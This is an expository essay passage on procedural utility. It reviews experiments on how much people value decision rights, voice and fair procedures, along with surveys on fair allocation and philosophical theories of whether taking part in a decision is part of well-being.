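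A decision right is the authority to make a given choice oneself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised a way to measure how much someone values a decision right apart from the money it brings, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) explains the method and repeats the experiment in France and Japan.

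Two players, a principal and an agent, can carry out one of two risky projects. The principal starts with the right to decide and can keep it or delegate it to the agent. Whoever holds the right chooses the project and pays for a level of effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In one of the games, a successful project pays 220 points to the player it favours and 190 to the other, while a failure pays each of them 100. The cost of effort in points is its square divided by 100, so an effort of 60 costs 36.

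Both players decide in advance what they would do with the right to decide. The principal also names the minimum effort she requires from the agent before she will delegate. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, he gets the right, and otherwise she keeps it. Because she doesn't know what he has chosen, she does best to name the effort at which she is indifferent between delegating and keeping the right. If she named a different minimum, she might have to keep the right when she would rather delegate, or give it up when she would rather keep it.

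Suppose the principal would choose her favoured project and an effort of 60. After paying for the effort, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent decides, he will presumably choose his own favoured project, which gives her 190 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. If his effort is 40, her average is also 136. A principal who cared only about her average payoff would therefore set her minimum at 40.

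Suppose she sets the minimum effort at 60 instead. Delegating at that effort would give her a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100, an average of 154. She evidently considers this no better than keeping control for an average of 136. The 18-point difference could be what the decision right is worth to her, but her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings might also have affected the minimum she set.

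In the second part of the experiment, she therefore values the same two prospects as plain lotteries, without any decision to keep or delegate:

- The control lottery has the chances and payoffs she would face if she kept the right.
- The delegation lottery has those she would face if the agent made exactly her minimum effort.

Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received. The principal doesn't know that the lotteries come from her earlier choices. For each one, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing it. The computer then draws a payment at random. She receives that payment if it is at least as large as the amount she stated, and plays the lottery otherwise. This gives her no reason to misstate how much the lottery is worth to her.

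Say she values the control lottery at 136 points and the delegation lottery at 154. In the first part, keeping control and delegating at her minimum were equally good for her. The value of the right must therefore make up the difference:

*value of the right = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery = 154 − 136 = 18*

If she dislikes risk or wants the other player to do well, this affects both her values for the lotteries and the minimum she set, so it should cancel out.

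Ferreira and colleagues calculate that the average value of the decision right in the original Swiss experiment was 27 points. In France and Japan, the average was between 19 and 42 points, depending on the version of the experiment, which means that participants valued the delegation lotteries 13% to 25% more highly than the control lotteries. In the French sessions, 40 points were worth €1. Across all versions, 89% of principals put a positive value on the decision right.

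Neri and Rommeswinkel note in *Decision Rights* (2014) that the original experiment produced higher values when more money was at stake and when the players' interests were more closely aligned. If principals kept control mainly because they feared the agent would choose a project bad for them, aligned interests should have reduced the value.

The method relies heavily on the minimum that each principal sets. Someone who sets it too high, out of caution or because she hasn't fully understood the game, will seem to value the right to decide. People who valued this right highly in one game were only moderately inclined to do so in the others. Ferreira and colleagues describe the experiment as fairly abstract and demanding.

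### Betting on oneself

Overconfidence could also explain why people hold on to decisions. An employee may refuse to delegate a report because she wrongly believes that nobody else could write it as well. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tested this explanation with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves answering one question correctly or on a partner answering a different question correctly. They also estimated their own and their partner's chances of being right.

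Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had only wanted to maximize their earnings. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to do it. Overconfident participants bet on themselves too often, but they also give themselves high estimates. Comparing their bets with their own estimates therefore keeps overconfidence out of this premium, provided they report what they believe.

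An earlier version of *The Control Premium* reports that participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people who knew the true chances would be. Overconfidence explained some of this difference, but at least 34% of it could be explained only by a wish for control. Overconfidence may therefore explain much, but not all, of people's reluctance to rely on others.

Nobody in the quiz has to obey anyone else. According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, the partner doesn't know whether someone else's money depends on the answer, so participants who bet on themselves aren't stopping another person from deciding for them. They may bet on themselves because they enjoy winning through their own knowledge. In Deci and Ryan's terms, that would serve the need for competence at least as much as the need for autonomy.

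### Autonomy, power or interference?

A principal might keep a decision because she wants to carry out her own plan, enjoys affecting someone else's earnings, or dislikes having someone else affect hers. Ferreira and colleagues tried to separate these motives by replacing the human agent with a simple computer program. The program always chose the project that favoured the agent's side and picked its effort at random.

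In one version, the principal played against the program alone, so she had no power over anyone and no human could interfere with her earnings. In another, the program decided for a passive human, so the principal had power over that person's earnings but still faced no human interference. The difference between these two versions measures the value of power. The difference between the original experiment and the version with the passive human measures the value of independence from another person. Ferreira and colleagues attribute any premium that remains when the principal plays against the program alone to "self-reliance", the wish to carry out one's own decision.

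| Average value in points | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence from another person | −1.1 | −12.1 |

In both countries, only self-reliance was significant at the 5% level, although Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. Their finding resembles the idea in *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* that people want their results to be their own doing.

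However, each version had only 41 to 58 principals in each country, so the estimates for power and independence are imprecise. The figure for self-reliance also includes anything else that makes people value control when they face a program. Ferreira and colleagues ran extra sessions to check whether people disliked leaving the result to chance, and found no sign that they did. But if some principals set their minimum too high by mistake, that would also be counted as self-reliance.

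Neri and Rommeswinkel reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, a participant bids for the right to choose a card that determines her own payoff and sometimes also her partner's. If her bid fails, her partner chooses the card he prefers, which leaves her with an even chance of a high or a low payoff. Suppose these are 75 and 25 points. Winning the right raises her average payoff from 50 to 75, so she should bid up to 25 if she cares only about the average. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured attitudes to risk separately and found that people bid more than those attitudes could explain. The excess averaged about 20% of the difference between the high and low payoffs, or 10 points in this example.

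In most sessions, winning the decision right gave the participant a choice and also prevented her partner from choosing for her. To separate these two effects, Neri and Rommeswinkel ran a version in which the winner got a box with only one card. Winning gave her nothing to choose and no power over her partner, but it still kept the partner from determining her payoff. Participants overbid by about as much as before. The researchers conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference, and find only weak evidence that people value freedom of choice or power.

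The two studies disagree partly because Ferreira and colleagues remove the other person, while Neri and Rommeswinkel remove the choice. Both find that a premium remains, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to self-reliance and Neri and Rommeswinkel to a dislike of interference. If people overvalued control in both experiments for some other reason, such as confusion, the same premiums would appear. The version with a single card also had only 22 bidders, and Neri and Rommeswinkel did not test whether people would have bid less if a machine had been choosing instead of a partner.

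### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a simpler method. They first look for two lotteries that a person likes equally. One lottery offers a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other offers an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers vary over ten choices. Someone who cares only about the average payoff will be indifferent when the larger prize is 2,100, because both lotteries then average 1,350 points. The researchers then measure how much the person would pay to choose between the two lotteries instead of having someone else choose.

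The person in the example can't get a better lottery by choosing for herself, because she likes both equally. She needs no skill, so overconfidence shouldn't matter, and the choice affects only her own payoff, so it gives her no power over anyone else. Yet the 1,422 online participants were willing to give up an average of 5.2% of the expected utility at stake to choose for themselves. For her, this would be about 70 points.

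If the researchers had misjudged which lotteries someone liked equally, she might have been paying to get the one she preferred. But about half the participants had chosen so consistently that the researchers could tell precisely which lotteries they liked equally, and their average was 5.3%. Freundt and colleagues also repeated the experiment with university students in a laboratory and got similar results.

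In another version, a coin toss replaced the other person, and the average premium fell by half. People therefore seem both to dislike having somebody else choose for them, as Neri and Rommeswinkel believe, and to want to choose themselves, as Ferreira and colleagues believe. This is probably the best evidence on the question, because the sample is much larger and the method rules out more alternative explanations. However, some of the premium in the coin version could reflect a dislike of leaving things to chance.

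However, choosing between two equally attractive lotteries is a rather trivial use of autonomy. The premium might be larger for decisions people care about, such as choosing a career, as Hume's account of the hunter would suggest.

Freundt and colleagues also gave participants established questionnaires on how much freedom and control they feel they have. Their answers were unrelated to how much they would pay to make a choice themselves. This makes it risky to use such experiments to explain why the self-employed are more satisfied, because someone who pays to make a choice doesn't necessarily feel more in charge of her life. The finding doesn't contradict Deci and Ryan, who hold that people need autonomy whether or not they value it.

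### Gains and losses

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) studied satisfaction as well as choices. In the first experiment, 79 students played a salesperson under two kinds of electronic manager. One told them to handle the sale however they liked, and the other told them which option to choose and made them repeat the task until they obeyed. Unknown to the students, the sales results were random, and their gains and losses were the same under both kinds of manager.

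The students were more satisfied with gains when they had been free to choose, but no more satisfied with losses. The result for gains is fairly direct evidence of procedural utility in the sense of well-being, because the money was the same. But the controlling manager was also rude, with warnings such as "Always do as I say," so some of the students' dissatisfaction may have been a reaction to the rudeness and not to the lack of choice.

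In a second experiment, which used cards, participants preferred to choose for themselves when they stood to gain either way. When choosing would cost them a lot or expose them to losses, most gave up the choice for a better payoff. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that the threat of a loss draws people's attention to the money and away from how they get it. People may also give up the choice because they don't want to be responsible for a loss.

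### When choosing is a burden

Participants in Freundt and colleagues' study varied widely around the average premium. Just over half (53.8%) would pay to choose for themselves, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. Similarly, 29% of participants in a 2017 experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva paid to let a coin decide between two lotteries.

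Agranov and Ortoleva attribute the coin tosses to a preference for randomising, but this can't fully explain why people pay to hand a decision to another person. Perhaps they want to avoid the effort of deciding. They may also expect to blame themselves if they choose a lottery and lose, whereas if someone else chose, they could put the same loss down to that person's bad luck. Either way, they would be paying to avoid a burden of making the decision themselves.

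People may also want to decide some things and have others happen to them. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* reports on choices between a popular option and a less popular one. More people ended up with the less popular option when they could get it by doing nothing, but fewer ended up with the popular option when they could get it that way. One possible reason is that people like to feel they actively obtained something attractive, but would rather not feel responsible for accepting something worse.

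If about a quarter of people would pay to avoid even a trivial choice, requiring everyone to decide for themselves will make some people worse off. Employers and governments could instead give people the right to decide and let them pass it to someone they trust. This would keep most of the benefit for those who enjoy deciding, but people who find choices tiring would still have to decide whether to delegate, and to whom.

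## Does fair treatment matter when the result stays the same?

Some decisions can't be left to the people they affect, such as who caused a crash when the two drivers disagree. A judge has to decide, and the drivers can expect at most a proper hearing. Thibaut and Walker studied disputes of this kind in the 1970s. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes their distinction between decision control, which is a say in the verdict, and process control, which is the chance to present evidence before someone else decides. Thibaut and Walker thought a driver wants process control, a form of voice, because her evidence might change the verdict.

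Lind and Tyler proposed a different reason in their 1988 group-value model, which holds that people's self-image depends partly on how the groups they belong to treat them. A judge who cuts the driver off implies that she doesn't count for much, so she would want a hearing even if nothing she said could change the verdict.

She may well want a hearing for both reasons, but only Lind and Tyler's reason would give her procedural utility. On Thibaut and Walker's account, a hearing has instrumental value because, like a better lawyer, it could help her win. People who lose their case are still glad to have spoken, but this proves little because they may have valued the chance of winning. A better test is to let people speak when it is too late to influence the decision.

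### Speaking after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley ran this test in 1990 and reported it in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. An experimenter set 179 undergraduates a goal for how much of a task to complete. Some could give their opinion before she set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none. The students then judged how fair the procedure was and how much control they had.

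Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke only afterwards, and then those who never spoke. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer. Students' sense of control accounted for only some of the benefit of speaking.

The late speakers could not have influenced a goal that the experimenter had already set, so Thibaut and Walker's explanation seems incomplete. It may still explain why speaking early was better than speaking late. But respect could also explain part of that difference, since asking for someone's opinion before making a decision is more respectful than asking afterward. The experiment therefore shows that influence is not the only reason people value voice, but it doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

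A student who spoke late might also have hoped that the experimenter would relent. Measuring the students' sense of control partly addresses this, if they reported it accurately. However, the students were judging fairness, and someone can think a procedure is fair without feeling any better for it.

People's motivation to speak also seems to depend on who is listening. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which this motivation varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. Both explanations allow for this, because a powerful listener can do more about a complaint and attention from a respected listener means more to the speaker.

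### Sham consultation

If a hearing is a sign of respect, a fake one should be insulting. For example, a manager might ask staff for comments on a reorganisation, and they later find out that she had signed the contracts a week before asking. The late speakers in the 1990 experiment were not misled in this way, because they knew that the goal was already set.

In a 1987 study of citizens' dealings with the police and courts, Tyler found that a chance to speak made people think a procedure fairer, even when they had no influence over the decision, but only if they believed the authority had considered what they said. Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect" in 1979. Having a say usually made an unfair result easier to accept, but it could make it harder to accept when people learned that others also thought the result unfair. Perhaps this agreement convinced them that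 their objection was reasonable and that the decision-maker had ignored it.

An experiment by Audrey Korsgaard and colleagues, included in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, shows how a leader can avoid this reaction. It involved 109 managers working on a strategy exercise in 20 teams. Some leaders showed that they were listening by taking notes and rephrasing what people said, and others did not. The leader's decision then either followed the team's preferences or went against them. Signs of listening made more difference to the managers' commitment to the decision when it went against their team's preferences.

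A leader who has already made a decision can still take notes to appear to be listening. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". People resent a sham consultation when they discover it, so studies of resentment can't measure how often shams go undetected.

### Litigants who could refuse an award

In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993) studied lawsuits with much higher stakes, involving sums of up to $800,000 according to Frey and colleagues. These were contract and injury cases that American federal courts had ordered into arbitration. An arbitrator heard each case and made an award, which each litigant could accept or reject in favour of a trial.

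Litigants who thought the arbitration was fair were much more likely to accept the award. Their judgment of its fairness had a stronger effect on their decision than either the award or their opinion of the award, and both companies and individuals relied on this judgment heavily. Among litigants who thought the procedure equally fair, those who liked the award were only slightly more likely to accept it, if at all.

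Frey and colleagues use this study as a leading example of procedural utility. In their explanation, procedures affect people's well-being by giving them information about themselves. Lind and colleagues explain the result by a "fairness heuristic", a rule of thumb that people use to decide whether to go along with an authority. The two explanations are rather different, because someone can follow a rule of thumb without enjoying it.

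Even a litigant who cared only about money might follow this rule. Suppose an arbitrator awards her $60,000, and a trial would cost her $10,000. If the arbitrator examined the evidence carefully, she may expect a court to award about the same amount, which would leave her with $50,000, so she accepts the award. If he ignored half her documents, she may expect a court to award $80,000, which would leave her with $70,000, so she rejects it. Her decision depends on how fair the procedure was, but only because an unfair procedure suggests that she could get more in court.

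The correlation also doesn't show which came first. A litigant who is pleased with her award may remember the hearing as fairer than it was. Another who is tired of the dispute may decide to settle, then justify giving up by telling a researcher that the procedure was fair. These possibilities remain even if judged fairness accounts for the effect of the award, because the analysis assumes that fairness judgements influence the decision and not the reverse. To exclude them, researchers would have to assign litigants at random to better and worse hearings, which a court could hardly allow.

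### Why losers care more about the procedure

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 independent samples and found that procedure and result usually interact, which an additive model can't represent. A fair procedure makes more difference to how people react when the result is bad. People react worst to a bad result from an unfair procedure.

In one experiment by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, 102 students did a clerical task, and some were paid less than they had earned. Greenberg varied whether the method of setting their pay was sound and how considerately the experimenter treated them, and measured how much money they stole. They stole most when they were both underpaid and unfairly treated. Greenberg also studied a smoking ban that affected 732 office workers. A thorough and considerate explanation raised acceptance of the ban more among heavy smokers, who had the most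 to lose, than among other workers.

This pattern fits both procedural utility and the instrumental explanation. An employee may worry less about a small bonus this year if a fair procedure leads her to expect a better one next year. Under the group-value model, she worries less because the procedure has reassured her about her standing in the firm. Since both explanations predict the same interaction, observing it does not show that she values the procedure for its own sake.

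Folger suggests that people resent a bad result most when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have given them a better one. A rejected job applicant can easily imagine this if the firm lost half her application, but less easily if it tested everyone in the same way and explained the results. She could resent the first rejection more even if she cares about the procedure only because it affected whether she got the job.

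The pattern could also be an artefact of the rating scale. In a simulated trial run by the psychologist Stephen LaTour, winners under an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, so a fair procedure had almost no room to improve their ratings. Losers under the same procedure averaged 1.45. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reply that winners' ratings in most studies were well below the maximum, and that the pattern still appeared.

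It is less certain how common the interaction is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the studies in a meta-analysis because the studies measured too many different things. Their table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure, though they mention several others that found none. Some of the listed studies tested many combinations. For example, a study of 79 employees disciplined by their supervisors found 5 significant interactions out of a possible 18.

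### Losing fairly

The main exception is how people see themselves. Holly Schroth and Pri Shah gave 61 students a test of managerial skill and told them whether a recruiter would have hired them. They told half the students that the recruiter's procedure was objective, consistent and accurate, and the other half that it was unfair. The result affected self-esteem more when the procedure was fair. Stephen Gilliland found something similar with 270 students who applied for a real temporary job. When the selection test was closely related to the work, being hired or rejected made more difference to their confidence that they could do the job.

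These results support the idea that a fair procedure removes an excuse for failure. By the same reasoning, success should be more satisfying after a fair test.

In an experiment by Lind and Robin Lissak, 120 students took part in a simulated trial, and some learned that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. Those who then lost were very dissatisfied with the procedure, but those who won were especially satisfied with it, perhaps because they had expected to lose.

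The findings on self-esteem complicate the theory of Frey and colleagues, who define procedural utility through people's sense of self. Their theory implies that fair treatment supports a person's self-image, and on the group-value model it does this by showing that others respect her. But fair treatment also makes it harder for her to blame others for a failure. An accountant who is fairly rejected for a job may feel respected but less confident in her professional ability. The total effect on her well-being could be positive or negative, which may explain why Benz and Stutzer found that a say in pay questions benefited well-paid and badly paid workers about equally.

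### Does a better procedure make people accept a decision?

Most of the evidence on acceptance relates people's opinions of a procedure to their willingness to accept the result. It doesn't show whether changing the procedure would make people more willing, which is what a government needs to know if it wants them to accept a new tax. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

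They describe two steps by which a procedure leads people to accept a decision. The procedure has to make people think the decision was made fairly, and this has to make them more willing to accept it. The combined effect can be small even when the second step is strong. Suppose a public hearing raises fairness ratings by half a point on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of fairness raises acceptance by half a point. The hearing then raises acceptance by only a quarter of a point. Getting the result they want can make people both more willing to accept the decision and more likely to think well of the procedure.

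Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in 28 experiments, some with imaginary cases and others in the field. In one imaginary case, a municipality had to decide whether to ban religious symbols in its schools. Participants first said whether they supported a ban. They then read who would decide (experts, local politicians or citizens in a referendum) and what the decision was. Other experiments compared fairer and less fair versions of the same arrangement, such as experts who did or did not listen to the people affected.

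People cared about procedures, but getting the result they wanted had by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted the decision. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise reports from two survey experiments that people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Esaiasson and colleagues also found no sign that the procedure mattered more to people who had lost, which is a large failure to reproduce the interaction that Brockner and Wiesenfeld considered robust.

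Two differences between the sets of studies might explain this. Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect many people at once, while most earlier research concerned decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a building permit. A refusal that ignores what the applicant said is more personal than a vote in the town hall. Reading about a referendum may also matter less to people than voting in one. In Olken's experiment, Indonesian villagers who voted were much more satisfied than those whose representatives decided.

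People may also care less about procedure when they feel strongly about the issue. The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that how fair a procedure seems matters little to people with a firm moral conviction about the right result. Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found in Switzerland and the United States that procedures did not affect people's reactions to policies that were important to them. Hume's hunter must think the birds worth having to enjoy the chase, but people who care a great deal about a result may pay no attention to how it is reached.

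### Sharing out what is scarce

People have strong views about how to share out something scarce. In 1987, a survey of households in Zurich and West Berlin described a well at a viewpoint reachable only on foot. The owner had 100 bottles of water to sell at one franc or mark each, and on a very hot day 200 hikers wanted to buy one. Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi (1993), in *Economics Indoctrination or Selection?*, report that 78% of respondents thought it unfair to double the price. When another question listed the price rise with three alternatives, 73% called it unfair, while 57% objected to letting the local authorities distribute the water and only 24% to selling it on a first-come, first-served basis. Random allocation was the least popular method, and only 14% thought it fair.

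Souche and Raux (2006), in *Perception of the fairness of pricing*, asked 400 residents of the Lyon area similar questions about a shortage of seats on the high-speed train to Paris and a shortage of spaces in a company car park. The table shows the percentage of people who considered each method fair. The ranges for Lyon cover both temporary and recurring shortages.

| Method | Water | Train seats | Parking spaces |
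|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 76 | 33–37 | 68–69 |
| Someone in authority decides | 43 | 13–21 | 8–14 |
| Higher price, paid to the supplier | 27 | 10 | 7–10 |
| Random allocation | 14 | 4–17 | 12–17 |

Queuing was popular for parking but not for the train, which passengers normally have to book. Souche and Raux conclude that people judge a method partly by what they are used to. This makes it hard to say that queuing, or any other method, is fair in general.

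These answers aren't good evidence about procedure with the result held constant, since each method gives the water to different people. A higher price favours the rich and a queue favours early risers, so respondents may have objected to who would get the water rather than how the owner chose them. The Lyon survey shows how much it can matter who benefits. Between 28% and 37% thought the higher price for parking fair when the extra money went to the works council, which the staff elect. Drivers would have paid in the same way, and the main difference was who received the money. Between 70% and 96% also approved of giving priority to people with reduced mobility, presumably because they thought these people needed the places most.

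The low figure for random allocation of water may also partly reflect the questionnaire's example, which was selling to everyone whose surname began with a letter from A to M. A hiker called Weber would have no chance under that rule, so it is not much like drawing lots. But Souche and Raux asked about distributing places at random, without mentioning surnames, and found lotteries just as unpopular. Advanced economics students liked random allocation of water more than beginners did (38% compared with 18%), perhaps because they had learned that it leaves the seller no room for favouritism, but the comparison included only 45 advanced students.

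People accept lotteries much more readily in the laboratory, as Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found in *Fair Procedures*. In one of their games, one player proposed how to divide money, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. A fair draw between two unequal divisions was about as acceptable as an equal division. In another game, chance selected the offer, and players accepted an unequal offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased. This comparison is much better than those in the surveys, because the same unequal offer can come from either draw.

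The laboratory and survey results may not conflict. Two players in a laboratory have equal claims to the money, but hikers may feel that the person who got there first has earned a bottle, or that a child needs one more than an adult. A lottery ignores such reasons, which is an advantage only when everyone's claim is equal. The players were also deciding whether to accept a particular offer, while the survey respondents were giving an opinion about a method.

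Some people give others power over a decision when they could keep it all. In an experiment reported in *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), one participant decided how to divide $10 with another, but first chose whether the other could reject the offer. A rejection left both with nothing. Half the students (26 of 52) and 61% of online participants (33 of 54) gave the other person this veto, although someone who cared only about the division would have kept full control. Many still gave it in a version where they could have kept the whole $10 without the other person ever hearing of the experiment. Shor attributes this to a basic preference for giving others a voice, but a veto also gives them decision control. The experiment doesn't show whether either person was happier as a result.

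### Fair, acceptable and satisfying

Most of the research covers whether people think a decision is fair or accept it, but procedural utility, as Frey and colleagues define it, refers only to well-being. An employee can think that her firm set her pay fairly and accept the decision, yet still be miserable. Another might feel better after shouting at the manager, though she neither accepts the decision nor thinks it fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while opinions of the institution depend more on the procedure. Fair procedures in court may therefore improve people's opinion of the courts more than their feelings about losing.

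Workplace studies come closer to measuring well-being. Frey and colleagues report that fair procedures are related to employees' satisfaction even after researchers account for what employees receive and how fairly the firm distributes it. But this may be because satisfied employees are more likely to judge their firm's procedures fair.

A study of a manufacturing plant by John Schaubroeck and colleagues is less open to this objection. The plant had frozen the pay of its salaried staff for a year. The researchers assigned about half of the 173 participants to workshops, which explained that senior managers had tried to take employees' concerns into account and had applied the freeze impartially. The others did not receive this information. Both groups therefore had the same pay freeze but different knowledge of the process behind it.

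Among employees who had not attended the workshops, those who suffered more hardship from the freeze had much less trust in the management and commitment to the firm. Hardship made no difference to either among those who had attended. General job satisfaction, which is closer to well-being than anything the arbitration study measured, showed a similar pattern. However, employees who learned that the managers had acted fairly might also have expected a pay rise once the freeze was over. A workshop that explained the procedure but made clear that pay would stay frozen could separate relief about future pay from satisfaction with how the managers had made the decision.

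## Does valuing a process show that it is good for the person?

Workers, voters and litigants often value the way others make decisions about them, and some are more satisfied when they get the process they prefer. Whether the process is good for them also depends on what makes something good for a person. Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in itself and not just as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three families, based on pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

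Suppose Nina and Omar vote by post in a referendum on a new tram line. Both vote in favour, and the proposal wins by thousands of votes. But a clerk shredded Omar's ballot before the count, and nobody will ever find out. Nina and Omar get the same tram line and are equally content with it, so Nina can be better off than Omar only if having her vote counted was good for her.

### If only feelings count

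According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Nina and Omar are then equally well off, because Omar's false belief that he took part makes him as content as a true one would. For a hedonist, a process can cause well-being but can't be part of it. A convincing imitation would do as much good as the real process, even if it were designed to give people a false sense of influence.

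Frey and colleagues describe procedural utility as non-instrumental because it doesn't depend on the results of the decision. Philosophers use "non-instrumental" more strictly. A hedonist could agree that litigants enjoy a fair hearing whatever the verdict, but would still say that the hearing has only instrumental value, because it is good only for the feelings it produces. So procedural utility, as Frey and colleagues define it, can exist even if hedonism is true.

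The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974). The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know you were on it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. Omar's morning was like a few minutes on the machine, since he had the experience of helping to decide about the tram line but didn't actually help.

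Omar's case avoids some distractions of the original. People might refuse the machine because they don't want to leave their families or live in an invented world. Omar stays in the real world and really chooses how to vote, and the only thing he lacks is having his vote counted.

A hedonist could reply that Nina's experience differed from Omar's because hers was an experience of really voting, even though neither of them could have told the two experiences apart. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if facts Omar can't detect can change what his experience is, it is hard to see why they shouldn't affect its value directly.

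A more promising reply for hedonists is to explain why the objection seems so convincing. People enjoy an activity more when they are absorbed in it, and they become absorbed more easily if they think it is worthwhile apart from the enjoyment, as Hume's hunter does. Voters who thought that only the pleasant feeling mattered would probably enjoy voting less. A hedonist can therefore welcome the belief that a real vote is better than a fake one and still deny that Omar is worse off.

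People may also think Omar is worse off largely because the clerk wronged him, not just because he had no part in the decision. If his ballot had instead slipped behind a radiator at the counting office, he would still have had no part in the decision, but nobody would have cheated him, and it is much less obvious that his life would have gone any worse.

### If getting what one wants counts

Desire theories can treat a process as part of a person's good. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, even if the person feels no satisfaction. Omar can therefore be worse off than Nina without knowing it.

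Whether he is worse off depends on what he wanted. If he only wanted the tram line, or wanted to do his duty by posting a ballot, he got what he wanted. If he wanted the officials to count his vote only to help get the tram line, the loss of his vote did not make him worse off. He is worse off only if he wanted to take part in the decision for its own sake, so on these theories a process is part of the good of only some people.

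Theories in this family also differ on which preferences matter. Fumagalli distinguishes people's actual preferences, the informed preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. He defends theories based on informed preferences. Actual preferences are often based on mistakes, while critics of theories based on ideal preferences object that a fully informed version of a person might be too different from her to be a guide to what is good for her.

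One reason to require that desires be informed is the case of an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. He might be better off outside. Similarly, a woman who has always lived under an absolute ruler might have no wish to vote, but might want to if she knew more about voting. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the informed-desire theory, a vote would not benefit her until she came to want one, because before then it would not satisfy any desire she has.

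A more basic objection is that desire theories get the explanation backwards. Omar presumably wants his vote to count because he thinks being part of the decision is worthwhile. If someone asked him why it was worthwhile, "I want it" would be a poor answer. If he is right about its value, his desire responds to that value and doesn't create it.

### If some things are good for people anyway

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Some of these theories include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. This makes it plausible that choosing one's own career is part of a good life, but autonomy fits voting less well. Nina cast one vote among many thousands and did not change the result, so she had hardly more control over her life than Omar. She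 also achieved little more than he did. Omar tried to take part and failed, but successfully posting a ballot is not a great achievement.

A perfectionist, who thinks things are good for people because they develop human nature, might value the exercise of reason. If Nina and Omar both read the arguments and thought about them, they both had this good before the clerk touched the ballots. If the good is instead having other people take one's judgement into account, only Nina has it. "Participation" is therefore too vague an entry for the list, because it could mean either.

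If well-being does include being part of the count, Nina is better off, and we can say so without knowing by how much. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls this dominance: one life is better than another if it has more of one valuable thing and no less of any other. We need to know how much a process is worth only when having it means giving up something else. Even then, Sen recommends using a range of weights when there is no good reason for an exact one. If a vote is worth somewhere between £5 and £50 a year to each citizen, referendums that cost each of them £2 a year are worthwhile and referendums that cost £100 are not, but the range doesn't settle whether referendums that cost £20 are worthwhile.

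Deci and Ryan's theory counts autonomy as a need, but that does not by itself put autonomy on the list. They call a need a "nutriment", and a nutriment such as food keeps people healthy without being part of their health. Evidence that people do badly without autonomy would show that it is an important cause of well-being, which a hedonist can accept. Deci and Ryan also define autonomy as an experience, and Omar had the same experience as Nina, so by their definition he was as autonomous as she was.

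Critics find objective lists elitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting the things on the list only when the person also enjoys or wants them. On this view, Nina benefits from taking part, but a neighbour whose vote also counted and who found the process a nuisance gains nothing. Omar has the enjoyment but lacks the good on the list.

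We can't use surveys to determine which of these theories is right, because Nina and Omar would give the same answer to a question about life satisfaction. Even perfect data from the Swiss cantons would show only that participation rights make people more satisfied. Whether the rights are also part of their well-being is a philosophical question.

### Caring about more than one's own good

Ruth wins a holiday in her firm's prize draw and then learns that a friend rigged it in her favour. She reports this, the firm repeats the draw, and someone else wins. Ruth has got the fair draw she wanted, but she has lost a holiday and may be no better off in any other way.

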